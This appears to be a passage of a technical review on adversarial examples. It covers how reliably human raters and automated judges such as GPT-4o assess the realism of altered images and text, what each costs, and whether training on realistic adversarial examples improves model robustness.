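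Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and found much less agreement. Zhou and Firestone's 88% figure counts people who did better than chance by any margin. On average, people in that group matched the machine on only 10.12% of the images, against 2.08% by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two groups matched it on half the images. Under Zhou and Firestone's method of counting, 45% of blindfolded participants would have been classed as agreeing with the machine.

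Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether the list of answers had helped people match the classifier, by giving them four labels for each of ten of the images. When the three wrong labels came at random from the other images, people chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the picture, the rate fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In that version, the choices for a glowing orange curve that the classifier called a volcano also included a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

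Realism studies have the same problem when they compare one attack with another. For example, the 78% preference for Zhao and colleagues' digits over those of the fast gradient sign method would have been lower against better-looking digits.

Zhou and Firestone's experiments are also a reason to check examples with people. In their first experiment, people mostly preferred a random label to the machine's for three of the 48 images. These three come closest to the ideal adversarial example, since people actively reject the machine's answer. The researchers could not tell in advance which images these would be, and suggested that human validation may always be necessary to find them.

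### Viewing time and people's own susceptibility

Adversarial examples can mislead raters too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer to each of ten image classifiers that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. They showed the photographs to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of patterns that interrupted further processing. Participants pressed one of two buttons to label each photograph, for example as "cat" or "dog".

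The changes, of 32 brightness levels, were visible on the screen and might simply have degraded the pictures. As a control, the researchers added the same changes upside down, which hardly affected the classifiers. Among people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 of 35 were less accurate with the real attack than with the upside-down version, as were 16 of 24 who sorted spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 who sorted broccoli and cabbage.

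Another test offered people only wrong answers. They might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the attack's target class more than half the time, so the changes had influenced which object they saw. Elsayed and colleagues claimed this effect only for people short of time, because people who could look for longer generally still recognised the original object.

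*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, found a much smaller effect without a time limit. Hundreds of people saw two altered versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, and chose which looked more like a cat. Even when no pixel had changed by more than two brightness levels, people chose the version expected from the attack 52% of the time. A neural network not used to make the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time.

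A rater with plenty of time is therefore unlikely to call a cat a dog because of such an attack. A rater who sees the image only briefly may do so, and other raters will tend to err in the same direction. The two-point effect hardly matters for a single judgement, but a search that follows people's choices over many rounds might amplify it. Neither study tested this.

### Practice, language, fatigue and unfamiliar inputs

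Raters can get better at this kind of task. In one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people matched labels to eight pictures that looked like television static, and were more accurate on the last trial than on the first. All eight pictures stayed on the screen throughout, so some of the improvement may have come from the process of elimination. Still, developers who have seen thousands of attacks will probably spot things that the user or guard they stand in for would miss. Specialist knowledge could also matter, but none of these studies compared specialists with other people.

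Language had mixed effects in the Dyrmishi study:

| English proficiency | Called altered texts "altered" | Found the altered words in suspected texts | Noticed added grammar errors | Gave the expected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited working | 54.8% | 42.7% | 31.7% | 72.4% |
| Professional | 64.6% | 43.9% | 40.1% | 72.6% |
| Native or bilingual | 57.0% | 48.4% | 45.0% | 70.7% |

Language proficiency made no real difference to the labels, so a panel of mixed proficiency should be adequate to check them. Dyrmishi and colleagues took the 64.6% to mean that people with professional proficiency were better at detecting altered text. But this group may just have been more suspicious of all reviews, and the comparison does not include how often each group suspected the original ones. Native speakers were the best at finding the altered words and noticing new grammar errors, which suggests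 that they did notice more of the changes.

Fatigue is harder to isolate. In a study that generated ambiguous digits, 400 people each judged 500 images, and the researchers excluded 154 participants because of their answers on attention checks. Some of those excluded may have tired during the session, and others may never have paid attention.

Inattentive raters tend to make an attack's images seem more realistic than they are. Veerabadran and colleagues pointed out that these raters choose between two options at random, which pulls the result towards 50%. If attentive raters pick the altered picture as the more realistic one 30% of the time and a fifth of the panel picks at random, the overall rate is 34%. Studies therefore screen raters, for example by checking time per image and looking for long runs of the same answer, as *SCOOTER* recommends.

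People also seem to mistake text they find strange for fake text. In the Dyrmishi study, participants identified 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear as altered, but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest. Suspecting unclear text is a sensible rule of thumb for word-swapping attacks, which do make text less clear. But real people also write unclear reviews, and some of the original reviews that participants suspected were probably unclear. The researchers did not ask participants why they suspected a text, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

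### What rater errors do to a training set

Suppose a search returns 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are realistic. If a rater accepts 80% of the realistic ones and 40% of the rest, the accepted set contains 240 realistic examples and 280 unrealistic ones, so only 46% of it is realistic.

These rates are close to those in the Dyrmishi study, where people accepted 78.6% of the original reviews and 39.7% of the altered ones as human writing. The match isn't exact, because some of the altered reviews may really have looked natural and because a developer chooses only among altered texts.

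Adding raters helps if their errors are independent. If each rater accepts an item with probability p, at least two of three accept it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is 89.6% for realistic items, where p is 80%, and 35.2% for the others, where p is 40%.

| Rule for keeping an example | Realistic examples kept, of 300 | Unrealistic examples kept, of 700 | Share realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
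| Keep everything | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| One rater accepts | 240 | 280 | 46% |
| Majority of three independent raters | 269 | 246 | 52% |
| Majority of five independent raters | 283 | 222 | 56% |
| All three independent raters accept | 154 | 45 | 77% |
| Majority of three raters with identical errors | 240 | 280 | 46% |

Using a majority vote of three raters instead of a single rater triples the labour and raises the share of accepted examples that are realistic by only six points. Requiring all three to accept works far better but discards nearly half of the realistic examples, so it is practical only if the search can easily produce more. Neither rule helps when the raters share all their errors, because the second and third votes always repeat the first.

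Adding raters to a majority vote can make the selection worse. If each rater accepted 60% of the unrealistic items instead of 40%, a large enough panel would accept nearly everything, and the share of realistic examples among those accepted would fall back towards 30%.

Random mistakes remove a fifth of the realistic examples at random, so the rest are still varied. But if raters share a bias, such as mistaking English learners' writing for tampering, the filter removes most of that writing, and the model is trained on few examples of a kind of text that real users will send.

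### Raters who use language models

The calculation for independent raters assumes that each vote comes from a different person, but recent evidence on crowd work makes this assumption less safe. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded their keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. Fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific appeared to have used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. All of them had approval rates above 98%. These figures are estimates, because the researchers could not confirm who had used a model.

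Attempts to stop raters from using AI had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use it, they found no sign that anyone did. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers. Language models can pass ordinary attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree", so raters who pass them may still have let a model answer.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers that they attributed to a language model. The share rose to 60% among those with more than five years of such work, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. When asked about the effects on research, 24 of 127 respondents mentioned that such answers are more alike.

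Both studies concern written answers, and a worker who only has to click "real" or "fake" has less reason to consult a chatbot. But if two of three raters paste a text into the same model and copy the same verdict, they decide the result regardless of the third rater's vote. If 80% of workers did this, about 90% of panels would have at least two raters copying, compared with about 3% of panels if 10% of workers did.

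Several of the older realism studies, including those by Xiao and colleagues and by Zhou and Firestone, recruited raters on Mechanical Turk years before chatbots were common. Repeating them there today could give quite different results. Having raters click their answers may not remain much of a safeguard either, because browser agents can operate a web page on a person's behalf. These agents became generally available only after Xu and Malkin had collected their data. In Xu and Malkin's trials, agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people, but their behaviour varied.

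## How well automated scores match people, and what each costs

Raters' mistakes justify replacing them with an automated score only if the score comes closer to a careful panel's judgement than they do. The most direct comparison for altered images is in *SCOOTER*, for which Dren Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate photographs and the output of six unrestricted attacks. They also scored the images with image-quality metrics and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate them.

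The attacks targeted a version of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that had been trained to withstand small pixel changes, so they had to make larger ones. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv recolours patches, and NCF gives each region colours common in that kind of region. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. All six attacks started from the same 2,966 photographs, which the researchers had checked by hand for watermarks, filters and borders.

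### Who got to rate

The study was open to workers on Prolific who said they were fluent in English and not colour-blind. They first looked at five test images in which coloured dots formed either a digit or nothing, and a single mistake ended their participation. They then saw six pairs of pictures and had to find the edited picture in at least five of them. The researchers had made these edits by hand so that workers did not learn what a particular attack looks like.

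Those who passed rated 106 pictures, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The set contained 50 real pictures, 50 from one of the attacks, and six attention checks. Three checks were badly corrupted photographs, which raters had to call modified, and the other three contained a written instruction to pick a certain answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the six checks.

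The researchers kept 74 of 128 recruits in the first experiment. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension check, five failed the attention checks, and 16 left for other reasons, such as technical problems. Over all six experiments, they kept 346 of 599 recruits (58%).

Many people who failed the colour test never chose "I don't see a digit", which suggests that some were inattentive rather than colour-blind. The pass mark for the comprehension check seems to matter little. When the researchers added seven people who had found only four of the six edited pictures, the average rating of cAdv's pictures changed from −1.67 to −1.65.

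The advertisement asked workers how good they were at detecting modified images, and correct answers moved them up a leaderboard, so these raters were probably harder to fool than casual viewers.

### Showing that two sets of pictures look the same

To call an attack imperceptible, the researchers wanted altered pictures to get practically the same average rating as real ones. The usual statistical test can't establish this. It asks whether the data would be surprising if there were no difference, and a small or noisy study may find nothing surprising even when the difference is large. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the averages differ by more than some margin until the data rule that out:

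$$\Delta=\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{altered}},\qquad \text{reject both}\quad \Delta<-0.2\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta>0.2$$

Rejecting both at the 5% level amounts to finding that a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. Two invented studies show how far the tests can diverge:

| | Observed gap | Standard error | Usual test | 90% interval | Same to within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
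| Few raters | 0.40 | 0.30 | No significant difference | −0.09 to 0.89 | Not shown |
| Many raters | 0.10 | 0.05 | Significant difference | 0.02 to 0.18 | Shown |

Researchers using the usual test would call the small study's attack undetectable and the large study's attack detectable, even though the large study provides much better evidence of a good attack.

The margin of 0.2 came from the first three experiments. For each attack, the researchers simulated 50 million panels of 50 randomly drawn participants and measured how much the average rating of real pictures varied. The largest spread was in the SemanticAdv experiment, where the full average was 0.921 and the simulated averages ran from 0.748 to 1.114. No simulated average was more than 0.193 from the full average, so a margin of 0.2 covers ordinary fluctuation. But it doesn't show that a gap of 0.2 is harmless, because somebody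 who has to get thousands of pictures past a moderator might care about a smaller one.

AdvPP was the best of the six attacks. In its experiment, real pictures averaged 0.587 and altered ones −0.519, a gap of 1.106, which is more than five times the equivalence margin of 0.2. The data easily ruled out a gap below −0.2, but the p-value for the test against a gap above 0.2 was 1.000. Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove a difference, but a p-value this close to 1 means that the reverse test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would give a p-value close to zero. The same is true of the other five attacks, so raters could distinguish the output of all six from photographs.

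The researchers later tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which builds its examples against other models and works only if they also fool the target. Its altered pictures averaged −0.518 and the real ones 0.487, so the gap was slightly smaller than AdvPP's. But the attack fooled the target model with only 108 of the 2,966 pictures.

Good fakes also made people doubt the real photographs. Real pictures averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in the experiments with the three colour attacks and DiffAttack, but only 0.72 alongside ACA's pictures and 0.59 alongside AdvPP's. Raters also took longer in the ACA and AdvPP experiments, at 8.3 or 8.4 seconds per picture, compared with 5.9 to 6.6 in the others. A developer therefore can't reuse a cut-off score from one batch of pictures on another. An average of 0.6 would be low for a photograph shown among NCF's garish recolourings, but normal for one shown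 among AdvPP's pictures.

### People, metrics and GPT-4o on the same attacks

The table orders the attacks by how realistic their pictures looked to people. For the combined metrics, the researchers ranked the attacks on eight automated measures and gave each attack 0 to 5 points per measure. The last column is the share of altered pictures that GPT-4o rated negatively.

| Attack | Attack success rate | People's average, altered | Gap to real pictures | Combined metrics (of 40) | GPT-4o's average, altered | GPT-4o recognised as altered |
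|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.50 | 29% |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 1.98 | 21 | −0.91 | 89% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 1.87 | 11 | −0.63 | 61% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 2.39 | 21 | −1.51 | 89% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 2.59 | 19 | −1.41 | 90% |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 2.72 | 31 | −1.50 | 95% |

NCF scored well above everything else on the combined metrics, though people found it the least convincing. The rank correlation between the combined metrics and people's average ratings of altered pictures is −0.55, where 1 means the two orders match and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other. TOPIQ is the only one of the eight metrics that scores each picture against its original, and without it the correlation falls to −0.83.

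Fréchet distance, which compares the features of two whole sets of pictures, ranks the attacks in exactly the opposite order to people. This is partly an artefact of how often each attack succeeded. NCF fooled the target model with about 2,700 pictures and AdvPP with only 241, and estimates of Fréchet distance tend to be larger for small sets. NCF's set also contains nearly all the original scenes, so it resembles the originals as a collection even if every picture in it looks wrong.

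*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) illustrates another weakness of such metrics, using artificial weather and darkness. A completely black picture is statistically close to real night photographs, so it passes a metric based on the distance between features. Vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, rejected such pictures when instructed that objects must remain visible.

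GPT-4o did much better than the combined metrics at ordering the attacks. Its averages have a rank correlation of 0.77 with people's, and its one large disagreement was placing DiffAttack last, where people placed it fourth. With only six attacks, though, a random order would match the human order at least this well about one time in 20 (37 of the 720 possible orders).

### Why a good ranking can hide a poor filter

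GPT-4o rated only 29% of AdvPP's 241 pictures as modified, although people on average leaned towards calling them modified. A developer who used GPT-4o to remove obvious fakes would have removed about 71 pictures and kept 170.

GPT-4o's ratings of AdvPP's pictures had a standard deviation of 1.52 points. Over 241 pictures, the average is uncertain by about 0.1 points, and the next attack's average was more than a point away. The average is therefore precise enough to rank AdvPP first, but a filter has to act on one rating at a time, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.

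*DiffSpot* (2026) had three vision-language models rate screenshots of real web pages and of copies rendered from code. All three rated the copies very slightly more realistic on average, but their preferences within individual pairs were essentially uncorrelated, so a filter would have kept different copies depending on which model it used.

GPT-4o had trouble with AdvPP partly because of the rating cutoff used to separate "real" from "modified". It gave real photographs an average of 1.81, about twice what people gave them, so even a rating of 0 or 1 suggested that a picture might be modified. The reported averages and shares imply that rejecting everything below +2 would have caught at least 45% of AdvPP's pictures and at most 15% of the real ones. Moving the cutoff helps, but choosing it requires pictures already known to be real or modified.

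The researchers also checked 15 metrics that compare an altered picture with its original, including LPIPS, against human ratings of individual pictures. The best metric's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and below 0.2 for the other four attacks. A shortage of ratings explains some of this, because NCF's pictures had fewer than two each on average. But AdvPP's had about ten, and the best correlation there was only 0.10. Raters never saw the originals, so similarity to the original may be the wrong measure.

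### Newer models as judges

GPT-4o's successors are better at some versions of this task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested models on 198 portraits, which they judged one at a time, as people had done in an earlier study. Two thirds of the portraits were generated. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 became the first models to beat the average young adult. The people were still better calibrated, meaning their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

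Performance depends on where the pictures come from. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), GPT-5.2 was the best of six models at recognising generated faces, with an average accuracy of 78.8%. But on faces made with Gemini 3, the six models averaged 50.4%, no better than guessing.

A realism filter should predict which pictures people will accept as real, but a detector that finds traces no person can see would reject pictures that every rater takes for photographs. Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, trained a small model to find local edits, rewarding it for drawing a box around the edited area and for recognising untouched pictures. It had the highest detection accuracy of the methods they compared, but the reward did not depend on whether a person would notice the edit. Someone who wanted a stand-in for raters could use the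 same training with people's verdicts as the reward.

Automated scores have had mixed success in matching human judgements. *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports correlations of 0.57 to 0.70 between a model's ratings and people's ratings of broad qualities of generated pictures, about as high as the correlations between people. But the model penalised visual defects such as unreadable text and glitches at boundaries too lightly, and these defects reveal that many pictures have been altered.

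In *VETO* (2026), five people and two models judged whether AI edits to pictures had succeeded. Gemini agreed with the human majority on 87.0% of 300 pictures, and two people agreed with each other 82.1% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a majority is less noisy than one person and so easier to agree with. If each person errs independently and equally often, 82.1% agreement between pairs means that each is right about 90% of the time. On that assumption, Gemini was roughly as good as one rater. Qwen, the other model, was clearly worse, agreeing with the majority 71.9% of the time.

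Model judges can also be unstable. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested 13 vision-language models and found that attaching an irrelevant picture changed 9% to 10% of GPT-5.2's verdicts, 12% to 15% of GPT-4o's and nearly 30% of one small model's. GPT-4o was one of six models that never passed a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators.

A model's ratings can also depend on which picture it sees first. To correct for this, *VLIC* (2025) shows each pair twice, in opposite orders, when judging compressed images. If the first picture always gets a two-point advantage, combining the two ratings cancels it out, but showing each pair twice doubles the number of requests.

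Among these newer tests, only *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) asked both people and models whether an adversarially optimised picture looked artificial. It used a single satellite image with added haze. Twenty-one of 30 people called the haze artificial, compared with 19 of 37 model votes. Chance could explain the difference. It is still unknown whether current models would do better than GPT-4o on pictures like AdvPP's.

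### What the judgements cost

A study of one attack with 50 raters costs about £215 ($293), including payments to people who fail the checks. It yields 5,000 ratings at about 5.9 cents each. GPT-4o cost about 0.17 cents per picture at June 2025 prices, or $4.90 for all 2,966 photographs. A human rating therefore costs about 35 times as much as one from GPT-4o.

Neither sum matters much for evaluating a finished attack, but both grow quickly when the judgements are used in training. Suppose a developer runs ten rounds of adversarial training and wants 10,000 candidates judged in each round. Either three people look at every candidate, at 7 seconds per picture, or GPT-4o rates each one once.

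| | Three people per picture | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost | About $17,600 | About $166 |
| Time spent looking at pictures | About 580 hours | None |
| Sessions of 18 minutes | 3,000 | None |
| Recruits, if 58% pass the checks and each works once | About 5,200 | None |

These figures assume that every picture is a candidate. If half of them were real photographs, as in the *SCOOTER* experiments, the cost of human ratings would double. The developer could save on screening by inviting the same raters back, but practice would make those raters less like ordinary viewers.

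Human judging can still be affordable if the attack is slow. ACA takes about 2.5 minutes of computing per picture and succeeds 43% of the time. If the processor costs $2 an hour, each adversarial example costs about 19 cents to make, and three human ratings add about 18 cents. For a word-swapping attack that produces thousands of sentences an hour, human ratings would account for nearly all of the cost.

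Models' price advantage also shrinks if they reason before answering. GPT-4o used about 650 tokens (the units of text or image data by which providers charge) for each request and three for its answer. Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to the portrait study. At those prices, a request and answer of the same size would cost about 0.7 cents. Adding 1,000 tokens of reasoning would raise that to about 5.7 cents, almost as much as a human rating.

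Waiting for people may be a bigger obstacle than paying them. If each of the ten rounds pauses for a day while raters work, training takes ten days longer. Having people steer the search is far slower. At an hour per round, the 180 rounds of Salamati and colleagues' pixel-level search would take more than a week. By contrast, a developer can send thousands of requests to a model at once.

Raters can also be paid less than intended or exposed to disturbing content. In the *SCOOTER* experiments, people who finished received £2.70, those who failed the comprehension check received £0.90, and those who failed the colour test received £0.10. When convincing fakes made the task take about 23 minutes, the £2.70 came to roughly £7 an hour instead of the intended £9, and the researchers now suggest paying up to £3.30. The advertisement also warned of explicit or disturbing content. This risk would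 be greater in a search for adversarial examples against a violence filter, because raters might have to look at such material for hours.

### Giving people the uncertain cases

A developer can save most of the human labour by using an automated score for the clear cases, as HiL-TV does when it checks the labels of test images.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one round produces 10,000 candidates, of which 3,000 are realistic. Candidates that score below one cut-off are rejected, those that score above a higher one are accepted, and three people decide the rest by majority vote.

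| Score | Realistic | Unrealistic | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 150 | 4,850 | Reject automatically |
| Middle | 1,500 | 2,000 | Ask three people |
| High | 1,350 | 150 | Accept automatically |

If we again assume that each person accepts 80% of realistic candidates and 40% of unrealistic ones, and that their errors are independent, a majority of three accepts 1,344 of the realistic candidates in the middle group and 704 of the unrealistic ones. Including the automatic acceptances, 2,694 realistic examples and 854 unrealistic ones enter the training set.

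| Method | Realistic examples kept | Unrealistic examples kept | Share realistic | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judge everything | 2,688 | 2,464 | 52% | $1,758 |
| Score alone, with half the middle group chosen at random | 2,100 | 1,150 | 65% | $17 |
| Score and people | 2,694 | 854 | 76% | $632 |

The mixed scheme costs about a third as much as having people judge everything, and it produces a better set of examples because this score is correct in about 90% or more of the clear cases. This result depends on two assumptions that may well be wrong.

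The example assumes that people judge the uncertain cases as accurately as any others. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people judged whether pictures were real or edited with AI. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the edited area, automated detectors failed and people also became less accurate, though not on every kind of picture. If each person in the example accepted 60% of the unrealistic candidates in the middle group instead of 40%, the realistic share of the training set would fall from 76% to 65%. Using people would then keep more realistic examples than using the score alone, but the realistic share would be no higher.

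The scheme also depends on the score rarely being confidently wrong, so the poor calibration of the models in the portrait study matters more here than their accuracy. A search that learns to exploit the score makes the problem worse, because the unrealistic candidates it finds get high scores and go into the group that nobody checks. If 1,500 unrealistic candidates moved from the low group to the high one, the realistic share of the training set would drop to 53%, while the cost stayed the same.

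Random checks of the automatic decisions can catch this cheaply. In the example, people would accept about 84% of the high group before the change and about 60% after it. A sample of 200 pictures with three ratings each costs about $35 a round and would make a drop that large obvious.

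## Whether training on more realistic examples makes models more robust

Paying people to pick realistic examples makes sense only if those examples produce a better model. A fair test would train three models on equal numbers of correctly labelled adversarial examples from the same pool. The first would train on examples that people call realistic, the second on examples chosen by an automated score, and the third on examples drawn at random. The test would then compare all three on ordinary inputs and on attacks that none of them had trained on.

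None of the experiments below makes exactly this comparison. Woods and colleagues came close with their chest X-rays, but their annotator selected images by label. The other experiments vary who or what produces the examples, or the rules the examples must follow, and realism usually changes along with something else.

### Imitating human attackers

*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) judges generated attacks by whether training on them helps a model withstand attacks that people write later. Its main dataset, ANLI, pairs a short passage with a claim, and the model must say whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowd workers wrote the claims in three rounds to fool a series of models. The researchers trained a BERT classifier on about 17,000 first-round claims and kept the second and third rounds for testing.

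They then added generated claims to the training data. Their first generator, direct imitation, is a language model trained on the human attacks to write a claim for a given passage and label. Their second, ICE, adds a small classifier that steers each word towards the intended label. ICE mostly recombines phrases from different claims. For example, it combined a claim about the population of Nassau County with one about a resort at Crystal Mountain to produce the claim that Crystal Mountain's population had grown.

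For comparison, they used TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which swap words in the human attacks, and CT-GAN, another text generator. They also had their own generators imitate claims that people had written without trying to fool a model.

| Added to the human attacks from round 1 | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 2 | Accuracy, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
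| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| CT-GAN | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Direct imitation of ordinary claims | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| ICE, imitating ordinary claims | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE, imitating human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Guessing among three answers gives about 33% accuracy, so only the last two models did clearly better than chance on the later rounds, and the differences among the others mean little.

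The two versions of direct imitation are the most useful comparison for realism. Both learned from sentences people had written, so their output should sound about equally human, yet the resulting models were 11 points apart on both later rounds. The benefit came from resembling the way attackers write, which raters don't measure when they are asked whether a person wrote a sentence.

The evidence of protection against later attacks comes mainly from ANLI. On a second dataset, of hate speech, the researchers measured how reliably the classifier ranks hateful posts above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ICE raised this score from 0.76 to 0.83 on the current round of attacks, but only from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the next two. Those last two gains are about the size of the standard errors. The later attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody tried to fool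 the improved models.

The number of generated examples may matter as well. In one test of direct imitation, 10,000 examples gave 32.3% on round 2, no better than the human attacks alone, while 850,000 gave 39.1%. (Another table in the paper credits the higher score to 10,000 examples, so the size of this effect is uncertain.)

Training on ICE examples lowered accuracy on SNLI, a set of ordinary claims, from 82% to 75%, and training on TextFooler examples lowered it to 13%. A score of 13% is far worse than guessing, so the TextFooler examples must have taught the model to give systematically wrong answers, which odd wording alone would be unlikely to do.

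### Realism as a stand-in for usefulness

Sinha and colleagues checked three common measures of the claims' quality, but did not ask people whether the claims looked real. TextFooler beat direct imitation on all three measures, although it was much less useful for training. Its claims had the right label more often (51% against 39% in samples of 100), fooled the classifier more often (98% against 87%), and were statistically more similar to the human attacks of round 2.

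The similarity measure is the closest of these to an automated realism score. TextFooler probably did well on this measure because it changes only a few words of a human attack. But slightly reworded copies of old attacks may teach a model little about new ones. Realism ratings could have the same weakness, since raters would judge many near-copies of a convincing example to be realistic too.

This evidence shows that such measures can fail, but not that they are generally useless. Judging from the reported p-values, the correlation between correct labels and usefulness was calculated from only three sets of examples, and the correlation between similarity and usefulness from seven. Such measures could also reject useful examples. On the hate-speech data, ICE produced "My work doesn't cater for pet dogss who're close to pet parents", which few raters would take for a genuine post, but training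 on the whole set still helped somewhat.

### Training on realistic images

The best results for realistic images come from Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*. They trained classifiers on equal numbers of ordinary images and the StyleGAN images that had passed their ten-step filter.

In this study, adversarial training slightly raised accuracy on ordinary images, which it often lowers. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5% on scenes and from 95.7% to 96.2% on faces. Results for outlining objects and for detecting them also improved by about a point each. To test the model under changed conditions, the researchers trained it to tell cars from cats on one collection of photographs and tested it on another, ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 91.4% to 92.0%. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but all five results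 improved.

The gains against attacks were much larger. The table shows accuracy on scenes, with an asterisk where the model had trained on that attack.

| Training method | Ordinary images | StyleGAN attack | Pixel changes | Spatial distortion | Recolouring | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN images | 89.5% | 78.4%* | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1%* |
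| Pixel changes | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7%* | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |

Poursaeed and colleagues report an average accuracy on unseen attacks of 42.1% for their StyleGAN model and 36.5% for perceptual adversarial training, the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Each average excludes the attack used to train that model, so the two averages cover different attacks. On the three attacks that neither model was trained on, the StyleGAN model still does better, with an average of 46.5% against 43.0%. Its advantage on ordinary images is very large.

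The researchers attribute the result to both realism and diversity. In support of realism, they found that training on the generated images of Song and colleagues lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.1 to 1.4 points, and that those images lay further from real photographs in a plot of image features. But the two methods also differ in their generators, classifiers and range of changes, which could also explain the gap. The ten-step limit doesn't explain the result by itself either, because accuracy on ordinary images still fell when the researchers limited the steps of a pixel attack. A cleaner test would keep StyleGAN and change only the filter, training one model on everything the search returns and another on the images that workers judge to be real.

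### When people write the attacks

If human writing counts as realistic, experiments on text that people write to fool a model should show whether realistic attacks are good training data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran the most carefully controlled of these experiments in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowd workers to two groups that wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages, one earning a bonus for each question that fooled a model and the other working with no model involved. The project cost about $50,000 and took seven months.

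The researchers made three training sets with equal numbers of questions for each passage. The first contained every question that had fooled the model, the second a random sample of all the adversarial workers' questions, and the third ordinary questions. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over three adversarial test sets and twelve outside ones, for questions written against BERT.

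| Training questions | Adversarial tests, BERT | Adversarial tests, RoBERTa | Outside tests, BERT | Outside tests, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, only those that fooled the model | 16.9% | 32.8% | 23.4% | 38.0% |
| Adversarial, drawn at random | 19.5% | 33.5% | 30.2% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary | 17.7% | 24.3% | 33.2% | 43.9% |

Training RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on adversarial questions helped it a great deal on adversarial tests, but training it on ordinary questions worked better on the outside tests. The first two rows of the table roughly compare an automated criterion with random choice from one pool, and random choice did better in every column. Selecting only the successful attacks probably made the questions less varied. In a sample of 1,130 from each set, 50 of the questions that fooled the model began with "when", compared with 103 of the randomly drawn ones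 and 148 of the ordinary ones. A realism filter could also reduce variety if its raters share a bias.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, got a more favourable result by collecting data for longer. Their workers wrote claims about just ten paragraphs, over 20 rounds of 550 claims. One group faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round, another faced a model that never changed, and a third had none. Experts wrote a separate test set about the same paragraphs without trying to fool any model.

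Training on ordinary claims gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but then accuracy levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on claims written to fool the updated model reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary claims. Adversarial claims cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value in the long run. They were more varied and complex, and it was harder for a model to guess the answer without reading the paragraph.

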